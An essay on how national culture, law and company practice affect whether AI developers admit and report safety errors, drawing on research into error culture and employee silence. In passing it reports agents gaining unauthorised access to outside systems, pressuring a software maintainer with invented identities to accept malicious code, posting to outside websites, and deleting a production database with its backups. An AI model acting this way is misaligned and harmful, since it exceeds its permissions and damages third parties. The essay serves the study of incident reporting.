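# Admitting and Reporting Safety Errors in AI Companies: How National Culture, Law and Company Practice Differ

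## What it means to disclose an error, and who hears about it

When an engineer at an AI company sets a permission wrongly, or the company releases a model with a fault that nobody caught, someone has to notice the mistake and say so. The company also has to decide whether to tell anyone outside. Psychologists and management researchers have long studied why some people speak up about mistakes and others keep quiet. They attribute the difference partly to where people come from and where they work.

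It is much less clear whether this holds for AI developers. The question matters most for frontier developers, the few companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, because outsiders can see little of what happens inside them. These companies differ in the laws they work under and their position in the market, as well as in national culture. Very few researchers have measured culture inside AI companies, so most of the argument relies on evidence from other industries.

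### Errors, incidents and near misses

An error is an unintended and avoidable departure from a goal or standard. *Organizational Error Management Culture and Its Impact on Performance* (van Dyck, Frese and colleagues, 2005) distinguishes errors from violations, which people commit on purpose. An engineer who mistypes a network setting has made an error, while one who switches off a safety check to meet a deadline has committed a violation, even if the damage is the same.

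A clear AI example comes from Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. In July 2026, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that the company's models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security tests. A month later, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed this to a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment, which had left the models with internet access. The misconfiguration was the error. The models were also running without their usual safeguards against hacking, but Anthropic had chosen this for the tests, so it was a decision rather than an error, however it looks in hindsight.

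"Could have avoided" is harder to apply. In April 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, released an update that made one of its models flatter users excessively. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. This makes it unclear whether the error was avoidable or bad luck, and a company that would rather not admit an error could argue that it was bad luck.

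An incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or failure causes harm. This definition follows *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), drafted for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. Harm here covers injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. In April 2026 an AI coding agent (a system that writes and runs software by itself) deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, along with the backups, in nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours and customers lost reservations. The entry in the OECD's public incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), classes this as an incident because the harm actually happened.

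A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The *Incident Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes one from July 2026. During a security test, an AI agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several online identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused the code, and the institute's investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

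The institute calls this event an incident, but usage varies elsewhere too. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as "hazards", whereas Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count them as incidents. One tally can therefore include an event that another omits, even if nobody is hiding it. Near misses are also the easiest events to keep quiet, since no injured party is likely to complain. Mature high-risk industries look for them systematically, but according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), no widely adopted system does so for AI.

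### The four audiences

Disclosure means telling a superior, a regulator, other companies or the public about an error or incident. A company may be open with one of these audiences and secretive with another, as an invented case shows.

Marlow is an imaginary company that sells an AI agent for paying suppliers' invoices. One of its engineers loosens a permission setting so that the agent can pay without human approval. She means to do this on a test system, but the change reaches the live product. Over a weekend the agent pays 300 invoices twice, and on Monday a small customer cannot pay its staff.

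The engineer recognises her own change in the logs. She could repair it quietly and let her manager blame the bank. At Marlow she tells him, he thanks her, and the team writes an honest internal review. This is disclosure to a superior, and it can fail even when someone speaks up. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reports that a team inside OpenAI noticed problematic behaviour by the company's agents in late May 2026 and escalated it, but did not get an adequate response. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

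Marlow's lawyers then send the regulator a report with the logs attached. The public may not learn of it. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the reporting laws in the European Union, California and New York do not require anyone to publish such reports. A company's willingness to report may also depend on what the regulator does next. Wei and Heim argue that a system for learning from failures and a system for holding companies to account tend to need opposite designs, because people who expect a fine are less likely to volunteer information.

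The faulty setting belongs to a software component that two of Marlow's rivals also use. A warning would spare them the same trouble, but it would also reveal how Marlow's product works and give the rivals' salespeople something to use against it, so Marlow says nothing. Among real developers, such warnings can be very valuable. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched more than 141,000 past test runs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and found the three incidents.

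The public gets one line on Marlow's website about "a processing delay, now resolved". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes a real case in which the public was not told. Outside researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, and it promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

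A second hypothetical company, Orrin, has the same fault. Its engineers noticed the loose setting six weeks earlier but said nothing, because the last person to raise a problem lost a promotion. When customers complain online, Orrin's chief executive publishes a long, frank account and urges rivals to check their own systems. A newspaper reader would call Orrin the more honest company, even though an engineer would find it much easier to admit a mistake at Marlow.

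The audience for a disclosure affects what evidence can show about countries. Surveys of whether employees would tell their boss about a mistake measure disclosure to a superior, while counts of news stories measure what reached the public, so neither can substitute for the other. Audiences also differ in how much they hear. Ezell and colleagues point out that public incident databases usually lack an agent's activity logs and written reasoning, which the developer may hold and may consider sensitive. Without such records, even a truthful announcement can leave outsiders unable to work out what went wrong.

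### How workplaces treat mistakes

Shared norms inside an organisation can make disclosure more or less likely. In an error management culture, the norms are to talk about errors, detect and correct them quickly, and learn from them. Error aversion refers to norms of fearing, hiding or punishing errors. Van Dyck and colleagues measured both with questionnaires, and their error aversion scale includes the motto "Why admit an error when no one will find out?"

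Across 65 medium-sized Dutch organisations, analysing errors carefully and dreading them were only weakly negatively correlated (about −0.20, not statistically significant). A company can evidently analyse its errors with care while its staff still dread making them. The respondents were managers who had in mind errors like wrong orders and bad budgets, so the results are only weak evidence about safety failures at an AI developer.

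Employee silence means withholding concerns or ideas from people who could act on them. The engineers at Orrin were silent in this sense, though they told no lies. Whistleblowing means that someone inside an organisation reports wrongdoing or danger to people, inside or outside it, who can act on the report. In a just culture, an organisation punishes recklessness but not honest mistakes. In European aviation law, *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) formally defines a just culture as one that does not punish front-line staff for decisions that are reasonable for someone of their training and experience, but still refuses to tolerate gross negligence, deliberate violations or destructive behaviour.

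### Why incident counts mislead

It is tempting to skip all this and compare countries by counting incidents. But every count of reported incidents obeys an identity:

**reported incidents = true incidents × share detected × share of those reported**

The last term is the reporting rate, which is always specific to one audience. A company therefore has one reporting rate for its regulator and another for the public.

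Take two invented countries that use AI to the same extent.

| | True incidents | Share detected | Share of those reported | Incidents that appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 100 | 80% | 50% | 40 |
| Country B | 200 | 50% | 10% | 10 |

Country A has half as many incidents as country B but reports four times as many, because its detection rate is 1.6 times B's and its reporting rate is 5 times B's (0.5 × 1.6 × 5 = 4). If B adopted A's reporting rate and changed nothing else, its reported count would rise from 10 to 50, and newspapers would probably describe a safety crisis.

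There is a similar finding in medicine. Van Dyck and colleagues cite 1996 research by Amy Edmondson, who found that high-performing medical teams reported more errors than others. She concluded that these teams had a climate in which people could talk about errors.

AI developers detect well below 100% of their errors. Lemieux and Abouzeid note that OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of samples in the training runs behind two of its reported cases, and that Anthropic's first scan of its test records missed one of four incidents. Anthropic found the other three only because it went looking. Detection also depends on culture, so one cannot measure the two separately. A study of cloud services for generative AI, cited in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that humans rather than automated monitors had reported 38.3% of incidents. When staff keep quiet, the company detects less, so silence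 can lower both the share of errors detected and the share reported. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search, which shows that one company's reporting can also raise another's detection rate.

Real comparisons are more complicated than the table, partly because usage differs between countries. Mengesha and colleagues stress that raw counts also reflect exposure, meaning how much people use the systems. If country B's agents handled four times as many tasks as country A's, B would have twice the incidents from four times the work, so it would be safer per task.

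A public database also has to pick the report up. The large databases rely on news coverage, and *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, acknowledges that they miss unreported incidents and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. Suppose a database catches nine in ten of country A's reported incidents but only one in five of B's, because B's press writes in another language. The totals become 36 and 2, and A now looks eighteen times worse. Anyone who uses such a database to compare American and Chinese developers should expect this kind of distortion, though nobody can say how large it is.

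With good data, one can estimate the share of incidents that go unreported. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. AI incident data are far less complete. In Lemieux and Abouzeid's record of agent incidents for 2026, only the UK institute's report gave the total number of runs, and 10 of its 122 runs contained unsanctioned actions.

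### Four rival explanations

If developers in one country disclose less than developers in another, even after allowing for detection and exposure, national culture is one possible reason. People may have learned to defer to superiors or to protect their group's standing, which makes it harder to admit an error. Psychologists measure such tendencies with dimensions like power distance, the acceptance of unequal power. If culture is the reason, the difference should appear across many companies in the country, and also inside them, in disclosure between staff and managers.

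Law and politics could produce the same gap even if culture had no effect. Laws determine which incidents a company must report and whether employees who speak out are protected, and some governments may not tolerate embarrassing news. If law and politics cause the gap, it should change when the rules change, even if the people stay the same.

Companies in the same country also handle errors differently, which nationality cannot explain. Van Dyck and colleagues found that managers within a Dutch firm largely agreed about how their firm handled errors, but that the firms differed from one another. One retail manager did not want to discuss errors at length, while a manager at another firm tried to create an open atmosphere in which staff would report their mistakes.

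Market position is the explanation people most easily forget. A market leader attracts more attention from journalists and regulators than a follower, and it has more to lose from admitting an error, or perhaps more to gain from looking responsible. It also matters whether a company's models are closed or open-weight. A developer usually runs a closed model on computers it controls, where it can keep logs. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it elsewhere, so its developer may never hear of a failure and could have little to report even if it is scrupulously honest.

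These explanations often apply at the same time. If one country's developers are mostly leaders with closed models, and another's are mostly followers with open-weight models under different laws, a difference in disclosure between the two groups fits all four explanations equally well. Comparisons that hold something fixed are more useful, such as one company before and after a new law, or two companies in the same country. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic published incidents it had found in its own records, while OpenAI left the wiki episode for outsiders to reveal. Both companies are American, so national culture is a poor explanation for that difference. But this is a single pair of cases, and OpenAI had itself disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which may have prompted Anthropic to check its records.

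## How national culture could change what people do after an error

Airlines' accident rates differ a great deal between countries, even though airlines mostly fly aircraft of similar make and age and often send them to the same specialised firms for servicing. In *Cultural Influences on Errors*, the psychologists Gelfand, Frese and Salmon (2011) write that this suggests culture may affect how people handle mistakes, although they grant that the differences probably have several causes.

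Their theory divides the handling of errors into prevention, detection and management. Management is what people do after they notice an error, including whom they tell. At Marlow, the imaginary company whose agent paid 300 invoices twice, requiring two engineers to approve every permission change might have prevented the error. The engineer detected it when she recognised her own change in the logs, and she managed it by telling her manager.

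The three stages match the terms of the identity for incident counts. Better prevention reduces true incidents, better detection raises the share detected, and the reporting rate depends on management. A cultural trait can affect all three. Suppose strict norms cut a country's true incidents from 100 to 70, but also make staff so afraid of admitting mistakes that the reporting rate falls from 50% to 30%. If people detect 80% of incidents in both cases, the reported count drops from 40 to about 17. An outsider who saw only the reported counts would infer a 58% improvement, although true incidents fell by 30%.

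Gelfand, Frese and Salmon expect complications like these and call them "cultural paradoxes". They discuss power distance, uncertainty avoidance, individualism and collectivism, tightness, humane orientation (how far a society rewards people for being kind and generous) and fatalism. They offer propositions for other researchers to test, and these concern organisations in general, so any prediction about AI developers is an extrapolation.

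### What each dimension does to the cost of telling

Someone who has made an error has to weigh what admitting it would cost against what would happen if it came out anyway. Leaving conscience aside, she has reason to admit it when

**cost of admitting < chance of being found out × cost of being found out**

Culture can change each of these terms, and the change may depend on who is listening.

Where power distance (the acceptance of unequal power) is high, a junior employee who brings bad news to a boss may seem insolent, especially if the boss approved the plan that failed. Gelfand, Frese and Salmon use this as their example of an error that reveals something about the culture, namely that people with little power do not speak openly to their superiors. The best-known examples come from airline cockpits. High power distance should reduce disclosure to superiors but have little effect on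 conversations between equals. It can also increase reporting when a boss sincerely orders everyone to report mistakes, because people who defer to bosses should be more likely to obey.

Individualism and collectivism describe whether people see themselves mainly as independent individuals or as members of groups they owe loyalty to. In an individualist workplace, the person who made the mistake bears the blame and the damage to her career. But she feels little duty to protect the team's reputation, which makes it easier to go to a regulator or a journalist. In a collectivist workplace, her teammates share the consequences and have good reason to help, so telling them is fairly safe, but telling an outsider exposes everyone. Whom she tells then depends largely on which group she is loyal to. An engineer loyal to the whole company may tell the safety department but not the regulator, while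 one loyal only to her own team may tell neither.

Uncertainty avoidance is the degree to which people feel threatened by ambiguity and seek rules to reduce it. Errors are usually ambiguous at first, because nobody yet knows what caused them or whether the repair will hold. People who dislike ambiguity may therefore judge errors more harshly, which makes errors harder to admit. But they also tend to like procedures, and a procedure that specifies who must report what, and by when, makes reporting much less awkward. High uncertainty avoidance should therefore make people less likely to report errors voluntarily and more likely to report them when required.

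Researchers use the name "uncertainty avoidance" for two different measures. The Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede built an index that combines nervousness, a wish for stable employment and attachment to rules. The later GLOBE project asked managers in 62 societies how orderly life in their society actually is. Germany ranked fifth on the GLOBE measure and the United States thirtieth. *Are all errors created equal*, an experiment with American, Hungarian and German employees, casts doubt on the simple prediction that more uncertainty avoidance means a worse response to errors.

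Tightness is how strong a society's norms are and how severely it punishes people who break them. *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures* (Gelfand et al., 2011) surveyed 6,823 people in 33 nations, who rated statements such as "People in this country almost always comply with social norms." In nations where everyday situations left less room for choice, people were more dutiful and more concerned with avoiding mistakes. That should help prevent errors. But the same norms make admitting an error more damaging to the person who admits it, because other people disapprove of the error more strongly.

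Face, a person's or group's standing in the eyes of others, also matters, although it is not one of the six dimensions. People lose face over an error only if others learn of it, so telling a manager privately threatens it less than making a public statement. Face also gives people a reason to protect others. An engineer may stay silent about a fault because mentioning it would embarrass the colleague who wrote the code or the director who praised it. When discovery looks likely, concern for face can instead lead people to admit a mistake, because being caught hiding it may be more humiliating.

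### Where the predictions conflict

Under the inequality, tight norms discourage people from admitting errors only if they raise the penalty for admitting an error by a larger proportion than the penalty for being caught hiding it. Suppose the penalty is 2 for admitting an error and 5 for being caught hiding it. An employee then has reason to admit the error once the chance of discovery exceeds 40%. If tight norms double both penalties, to 4 and 10, the threshold is still 40%. Tight norms might even encourage admissions, if people in tight societies watch one another more closely and so discover more errors. A just culture lowers the threshold by reducing the penalty for admitting an honest mistake.

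Tolerance of errors presents a similar difficulty, because a forgiving society probably hears about more of its mistakes but may also take less care to avoid them. Frese, Brieger and Horvath, in *Towards a Concept of Error Tolerance Culture*, used GLOBE data from 58 countries to measure how far each tolerates errors. More tolerant countries had more entrepreneurial activity, but the researchers also linked tolerance to behaviours that can lead to shorter lives, more accidents and corruption. These are correlations between countries, and rich and poor countries differ in many other ways. Even so, they are a reason not to equate openness about errors with safety.

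Group loyalty might make members of a collectivist team quick to tell each other about errors but very reluctant to tell anyone else.

This flexibility weakens the theory, because a supporter can attribute a tight country's low number of reported incidents to either good prevention or concealment. The theory can fail a test only if someone predicts in advance whether tightness will increase or decrease reporting to a specific audience.

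### Predictions for AI developers

The countries with the most relevant AI companies differ on most of these dimensions. *What is culture, and how can culture be understood*, from a management textbook, lists China as high on power distance, low on individualism and medium on uncertainty avoidance. On Hofstede's published scores, the United States is low on power distance and very individualist. Germany is also low on power distance, France is considerably higher and Japan is in between. France and Japan both score high on uncertainty avoidance.

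The tightness scores in Gelfand's survey run from 1.6 for Ukraine to 12.3 for Pakistan. The United States scored 5.1, France 6.3, western Germany 6.5, eastern Germany 7.5, China 7.9 and Japan 8.6. Norway, at 9.5, was tighter than both China and Japan, so the scores don't divide neatly between East and West.

If law, market position and type of product were the same everywhere, the theory would imply roughly the following.

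| | A superior | A regulator | Other companies | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Most disclosure | Unclear; weaker pull from rules | Most disclosure, partly through individual staff | Most disclosure, partly through individual staff |
| China | Least, though close teammates may hear a lot | Reports when ordered, few volunteered | Little | Least |
| Germany | Fairly high, but errors weigh heavily on people | High under a clear rule, lower without one | Some, through formal channels | Less than in the United States |
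| France | Lower than in Germany | High under a clear rule, lower without one | Some, through formal channels | Less than in the United States |
| Japan | High within the team, slower up the hierarchy | High under a clear rule, few volunteered | Little | Little |

The predictions about superiors are the most reliable, because the theory is about how people behave at work. They follow mainly from power distance, which is also why the predictions for France and Germany differ there. Further to the right, executives and lawyers make the decision instead of engineers. They also have to consider share prices and lawsuits, so culture is only one of several influences.

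Reporting to regulators is the hardest kind to predict. High power distance should make a Chinese company obey an official who demands incident reports, but it could also make the company's managers reluctant to bring that official bad news. Officials may feel the same about their own superiors. We can't tell from the theory which effect is stronger, but it implies that the gap between required and volunteered reports should be wider in China and Japan than in the United States.

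Several findings would count against the theory. The most direct would be that engineers in Beijing and San Francisco, in similar jobs at similar companies, are equally willing to tell a manager about their own mistakes. Another would be a gap in willingness that is the same size for every audience. If Chinese staff hid errors from close teammates as much as from outsiders, loyalty to the group could not be the reason, and fear of punishment would be a better guess. A sudden rise in reporting after a new law would also be hard for the theory to explain. Supporters could reply that people high in uncertainty avoidance were waiting for a rule, but then reporting should rise more in Germany or Japan than in the United States.

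Comparing the Tokyo and Munich offices of an American AI developer would be a cleaner test, because the employer and its internal rules would be the same in both. If staff in the two offices reported errors to managers at the same rate, after adjusting for differences in their work, national culture could not matter much inside that company.

### Are the country scores any good?

All of this relies on country scores, which many researchers distrust. Hofstede's original scores came from questionnaires that IBM gave its employees around 1970. In a 2002 article, the management scholar Brendan McSweeney called Hofstede's model a triumph of faith and a failure of analysis. Hofstede (2002) replied in *Dimensions do not exist* that most of this criticism repeated old complaints about surveys, the use of a single company and the age of the data.

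One objection to Hofstede's scores is that questionnaires cannot capture something as rich as a culture. Hofstede agreed that they should not be the only method, but pointed to correlations between his scores and outside data such as national income and spending on foreign aid. He counted about 90 independent correlations in 1980 and more than 400 by 2001. These are good evidence that the scores track some difference between countries, but they do not show that the difference is cultural, and Hofstede himself wrote that they imply nothing about causes. For example, a score that tracks national wealth might predict error reporting because rich countries have better courts.

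McSweeney also objected that the staff of one company cannot represent a nation. Hofstede answered that he was measuring differences between nations, for which he needed well-matched samples more than typical ones. IBM employees in similar jobs were unusually well matched. He also gave some of the questions to 362 managers from about 30 countries at a Swiss business school. None of them worked for IBM and all answered in English, yet the main country differences appeared again. However, IBM may have attracted fairly ordinary people in one country and unusually adventurous ones in another. Matching by job would not correct for that, and I see no easy answer to this problem.

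The age of the data matters less if the differences are old and slow to change, as Hofstede believed. He kept only results that were stable across two rounds of the survey, and other researchers later repeated the survey with civil servants, airline pilots and bank employees, among others. These replications usually confirmed most of the dimensions, but not always the same ones, which is a reason to be cautious about predictions based on a single dimension, such as power distance.

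AI developers most need to know whether Hofstede's scores predict anything new. McSweeney (2010), in *How Not to Do Cross Cultural Analysis*, checked a case study that Hofstede had used to demonstrate the scores' predictive power, and found no such power. One failed example does not refute a theory, but Hofstede had already conceded that economic, political or institutional factors often explain behaviour better than culture does.

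Those factors are also hard to separate from culture. In Gelfand's data, tighter nations were more likely to have autocratic governments (a correlation of 0.47) and had less open media (−0.53), even after allowing for national wealth. She treats norms and institutions as parts of one system, each probably shaping the other. If a Chinese developer says little in public, we therefore cannot tell from China's tightness score whether the cause is employees' norms or government control of the press.

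Hofstede's own research is another reason to look at companies. He found that 20 organisational units in Denmark and the Netherlands differed strongly in their practices but only weakly in their values. He concluded that national culture lies mostly in values, which nobody can change at will, while managers can change practices with effort. Talking about errors and correcting them quickly are practices, so even someone who accepts the country scores can expect a determined company to depart from its national pattern. Researchers disagree about whether imported practices work when they conflict with the local culture. *Should Management Practice Adapt to Cultural Values* argues against tailoring management to local power distance.

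### From countries to people

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring what individuals are like from their group's average. Country accounted for only 13% of the variation in individual answers to Gelfand's tightness questions. The gap between the Chinese and American scores is about 0.4 of the typical spread of answers within a country. If the answers follow a bell curve, a random respondent in Beijing would describe tighter norms than a random respondent from the Washington area about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the two countries did not differ. The questions were also about the country, so the answers are even weaker evidence of how any one respondent would behave after a mistake.

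McSweeney (2013), in *Fashion Founded on a Flaw*, argues that writers on national culture often commit a more extreme version of the fallacy by assuming both that individuals resemble the average and that national culture determines what people do. This view leaves no room for other influences or personal choice.

A claim about organisations can hold even if some individuals don't fit the national average, because small differences can add up in a hierarchy. Suppose a report has to pass through five managers before it reaches the chief executive. If each manager passes on 95% of reports, 77% reach the chief executive. If each passes on 85%, 44% do. A modest average difference could therefore matter a great deal to a company, even though it would be useless for judging any particular engineer. This argument works only if the company's staff resemble the population the score describes.

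National averages for attitudes to authority and mistakes may well not describe AI researchers. These researchers are mostly young, many have studied or worked abroad, and companies choose them from a tiny pool. If any of these factors changes those attitudes, AI researchers could differ greatly from the national average.

Youth and education alone do not seem to remove the differences between countries. Gelfand's respondents had an average age of 30 and about half were students, so her scores already describe fairly young and educated people. Hofstede's business school managers had an international education and still differed by country. Selection is a more serious problem, because a company may hire people who are willing to argue, and neither survey can rule that out.

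Many AI researchers work outside the country where they grew up, so comparing them with their local colleagues can help separate the effects of national culture from those of the workplace. If people keep the habits of the culture they grew up in, a researcher from Beijing who works in San Francisco should remain more hesitant to contradict her manager than her American colleagues are. If speaking up depends mainly on the workplace, she should soon behave much as they do.

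## Surveys and experiments with employees in several countries

Psychologists have compared how employees in different countries deal with mistakes, but not at AI developers. Their respondents were mostly managers at medium-sized firms, people recruited through freelancing websites, and staff from various industries. The results apply to AI companies only to the extent that people who train AI models behave like other employees.

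Much of this research also comes from the psychologist Michael Frese and his co-authors. He co-wrote the theory of culture and errors that supplied the predictions, three of the studies that bear on it, and the Error Orientation Questionnaire, which several researchers have adapted. *Error Orientation Questionnaire (EOQ)* (Rybowiak, Garst and colleagues, 1999) reports a trial of the questionnaire with 478 residents of a German city. It measures people's attitudes to errors at work and how they cope with them, including whether they learn from errors, feel strain over them or cover them up.

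### Error management culture and company results

Van Dyck and colleagues reworded the questionnaire to study companies instead of individuals, so that managers described what people in their firm usually did after an error. They approached 300 Dutch firms and used answers from the 65 that returned at least three questionnaires, with about five managers per firm.

Firms with a stronger error management culture performed better. A firm one standard deviation above average on the culture scale was about 0.4 standard deviations above average at reaching its goals, according to the same managers. The difference was about 0.5 standard deviations on a consultancy's index of financial health, which did not depend on the managers' opinions but covered only 25 of the firms.

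A follow-up in Germany, with 165 managers at 47 firms, used profits as the measure of success. Firms with a stronger error management culture earned a higher return on assets in 1998, even after allowing for their 1997 return. The link was weaker, at 0.27. The researchers wanted to answer the objection that success makes companies relaxed about errors, rather than the reverse. Their design does so only partly, because managers received the questionnaire in autumn 1998, when their company had probably made most of that year's profit. A good year may have led them to describe their firm more favourably.

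Error aversion, which the researchers measured only in the Dutch firms, was not significantly linked to either outcome. If that is right, a company's staff could be frightened for years without it showing in the accounts. But a study with 25 firms could easily miss a real effect.

On a five-point scale, the German managers gave their firms an average of 3.43 for error management culture, and the Dutch managers gave theirs 3.22. The researchers did not compare these averages. In the GLOBE data, West Germany ranked second of 62 societies for intolerance of errors and the Netherlands ranked twelfth, so the Dutch firms should have scored higher if national attitudes determined how firms handle errors. The scores do not support that explanation, but they are weak evidence because the two groups of firms were not matched and almost all the German ones were profitable.

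Managers may also be able to create an error management culture on purpose. Horvath (2020), in *Learning from Errors and Error Management Culture in Teams*, put 180 people into 60 new teams of three. Some teams were encouraged to explore and learn from errors, while others were told to prevent them. The encouraged teams developed a stronger error management culture, and teams with a stronger culture did better on a creative problem. The effects lasted only where team members agreed about their culture. The experiment shows that instructions alone can change how people treat errors, though results from an afternoon's teamwork may not hold in a company with thousands of employees.

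### Americans, Germans and Hungarians

The experiments in *Are all errors created equal* used vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary situations. In one experiment, 118 Americans read about errors at work. The consequences were either severe or mild, and sometimes the reader was the one who had made the error. Participants reported learning more when the consequences were severe and when the error was their own.

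The researchers then gave similar scenarios to 588 working adults in the United States, Germany and Hungary, who were recruited through freelancing websites and paid about $2.40 each. Participants rated how much they would learn from each of six errors. They also described how their workplace handled errors, using the same 17 statements as the Dutch and German managers. One was "After an error, people think through how to correct it."

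Americans described the strongest error management culture, averaging 4.27 out of 5, compared with 3.91 for Germans and 3.81 for Hungarians. These gaps were 0.63 and 0.69 standard deviations, respectively. Americans also reported more learning than either group, by a little under 0.4 standard deviations. Germans and Hungarians barely differed on either measure. Horvath had found a larger gap in error management culture, of 0.80, between the 118 Americans and a separate sample of 121 Germans.

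This pattern is not what uncertainty avoidance would predict. Hungarians had the lowest average scores for being relaxed about errors and for learning from them, but Hungary ranks 60th of 62 societies on the GLOBE measure of uncertainty avoidance, so they should have had the highest. Horvath suggests that a moderate level of uncertainty avoidance may be best, because people who hardly mind uncertainty do not take errors seriously enough, while people who fear it become defensive. She also considers humane orientation, on which the United States ranks 26th, Hungary 58th and Germany 61st.

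Finally, she suggests that Americans pay attention to even small mistakes because they sue each other more, which can make those mistakes expensive. The cause would then be law rather than culture. With only three countries, almost any explanation that separates the United States from Germany and Hungary will fit.

Horvath also found that differences in error management culture could statistically account for the American lead in learning, so Americans may learn more because of how their workplaces treat errors. But the same people answered both sets of questions at one sitting, so a good mood could have raised their ratings of both the workplace and their own learning.

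### What a vignette can show

With a vignette, researchers can present the same mistake to people in different countries, which is nearly impossible with real mistakes, and they can change one detail at a time. Suppose they told engineers in San Francisco and Shenzhen the story of Marlow's loosened permission setting, and told a random half of each group that the manager had approved the change. If that half were less willing than the others to tell the manager about the problem, the approval would have to be the reason.

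Researchers can vary the manager's approval at random, but they can't assign people to countries at random, so the experiment could show the effect of approval but not why countries differ. If engineers in Shenzhen were less willing to tell the manager than those in San Francisco, the cause might be culture, job security, the courts, or the kind of person each company hires.

An engineer who imagines admitting an error to her manager in a vignette also doesn't put a promotion at risk, and she can usually tell which answer sounds better. Vignettes are therefore better at revealing what people think they should do than what they would do under pressure at work.

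The experiments with Americans, Germans and Hungarians are also limited because they did not measure disclosure. Participants rated how much they would learn from an error, but nobody asked whether they would tell a manager about it, and people can learn a great deal from a mistake without telling anyone.

### One employer in eight countries

Comparing employees of the same company rules out some alternative explanations for differences between countries. Zotzmann, van der Linden and Wyrwa (2019), in *The relation between country differences, cultural values, personality dimensions, and error orientation*, surveyed 464 employees of one international enterprise in China, Germany, Hungary, Japan, Malaysia, the Netherlands, the United States and Vietnam. They measured error orientation, which covers how people deal with, talk about and learn from errors. The American employees had the highest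 average score and the Japanese the lowest.

These employees evidently differed despite sharing an employer. This supports some national explanation, although local managers and employment law also differ between offices. The samples were also small: an even split would give 58 people per country, so only differences above about 0.36 standard deviations would be clearly distinguishable from chance.

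Employees who scored high on power distance had lower error orientation, in line with the theory. Uncertainty avoidance made no difference. Employees who scored high on collectivism had higher error orientation, the opposite of what would be expected if loyalty to the group made people hide mistakes. Perhaps people who trust their colleagues find it easier to talk to them. The overall score does not show whether they would be equally open with a regulator.

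Scores also differed by personality, with extraverted, agreeable, conscientious and open employees scoring higher and neurotic ones lower. Zotzmann and colleagues concluded that culture and personality together could not fully explain the differences between countries. The rest must come from something else about the eight locations or from the questionnaire.

### Why employees keep quiet in 33 countries

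The largest study, *International Differences in Employee Silence Motives* (Knoll, Götz and colleagues, 2021), surveyed 8,222 employees in 33 countries and 21 languages between 2014 and 2019 about why they stayed silent at work. Respondents thought of occasions when a colleague or superior had acted wrongly, inefficiently or immorally, then rated how often they had stayed silent for each of four reasons, from 1 (never) to 7 (very frequently). The reasons were that they believed speaking up would change nothing, that they feared the consequences, that they wanted to protect other people, and that they had a selfish motive such as avoiding extra work.

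The averages for some of the countries with notable AI companies, and for the whole sample, were as follows.

| | Nothing would change | Fear | Protecting others | Self-interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2.57 | 2.35 | 3.11 | 1.84 |
| Japan | 3.18 | 3.14 | 3.38 | 2.52 |
| Germany | 3.52 | 2.96 | 3.61 | 2.19 |
| Great Britain | 3.91 | 3.48 | 3.64 | 2.45 |
| France | 3.96 | 3.56 | 3.65 | 2.87 |
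| Canada (English speakers) | 4.04 | 3.85 | 3.86 | 3.43 |
| All respondents | 3.53 | 3.21 | 3.60 | 2.58 |

Chinese employees reported less silence out of fear than any other sample, and English-speaking Canadians reported the most, which most people would not expect. The study had no American or South Korean sample, so it cannot show how China compares with either country.

The Chinese figures may simply be true of the 264 people in Shenzhen who answered, whose average age was 33. Or employees who keep quiet at work may also keep quiet in a survey. Knoll and colleagues raise a third possibility, that people in different cultures see the same situation differently. Someone who does not regard a manager's bad decision as her business will not remember it as an occasion when she stayed silent.

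This is hard to resolve because the questions measure how often people stay silent, not what share of problems they stay silent about. For example, an employee in Shenzhen might notice 4 problems in a year and stay silent about 3, while an employee in Toronto notices 12 and stays silent about 5. The Toronto employee would report staying silent more often, even though she spoke up about 7 of her 12 problems (58%) and the Shenzhen employee spoke up about only 1 of 4 (25%).

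In countries with high power distance, where people accept unequal power, employees more often stayed silent because speaking up seemed pointless (a standardised coefficient of 0.38) or to protect others (0.40). They did not report significantly more silence out of fear. A law against retaliation would help frightened employees but do little for those who think nobody will act on what they say. Those employees need to see a manager fix something after a report.

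The results for collectivism were also unexpected. Loyalty to family and organisation was not significantly linked to any of the four motives. Where institutions encourage people to share resources and act together, employees less often thought that speaking up was pointless (−0.48).

These links between national scores and silence are fragile. They come from 22 samples, and the researchers ran 36 tests to compare nine cultural dimensions with four motives. Four tests were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about two. The result for institutions that encourage collective action would probably remain significant under a stricter test, but the two for power distance might not.

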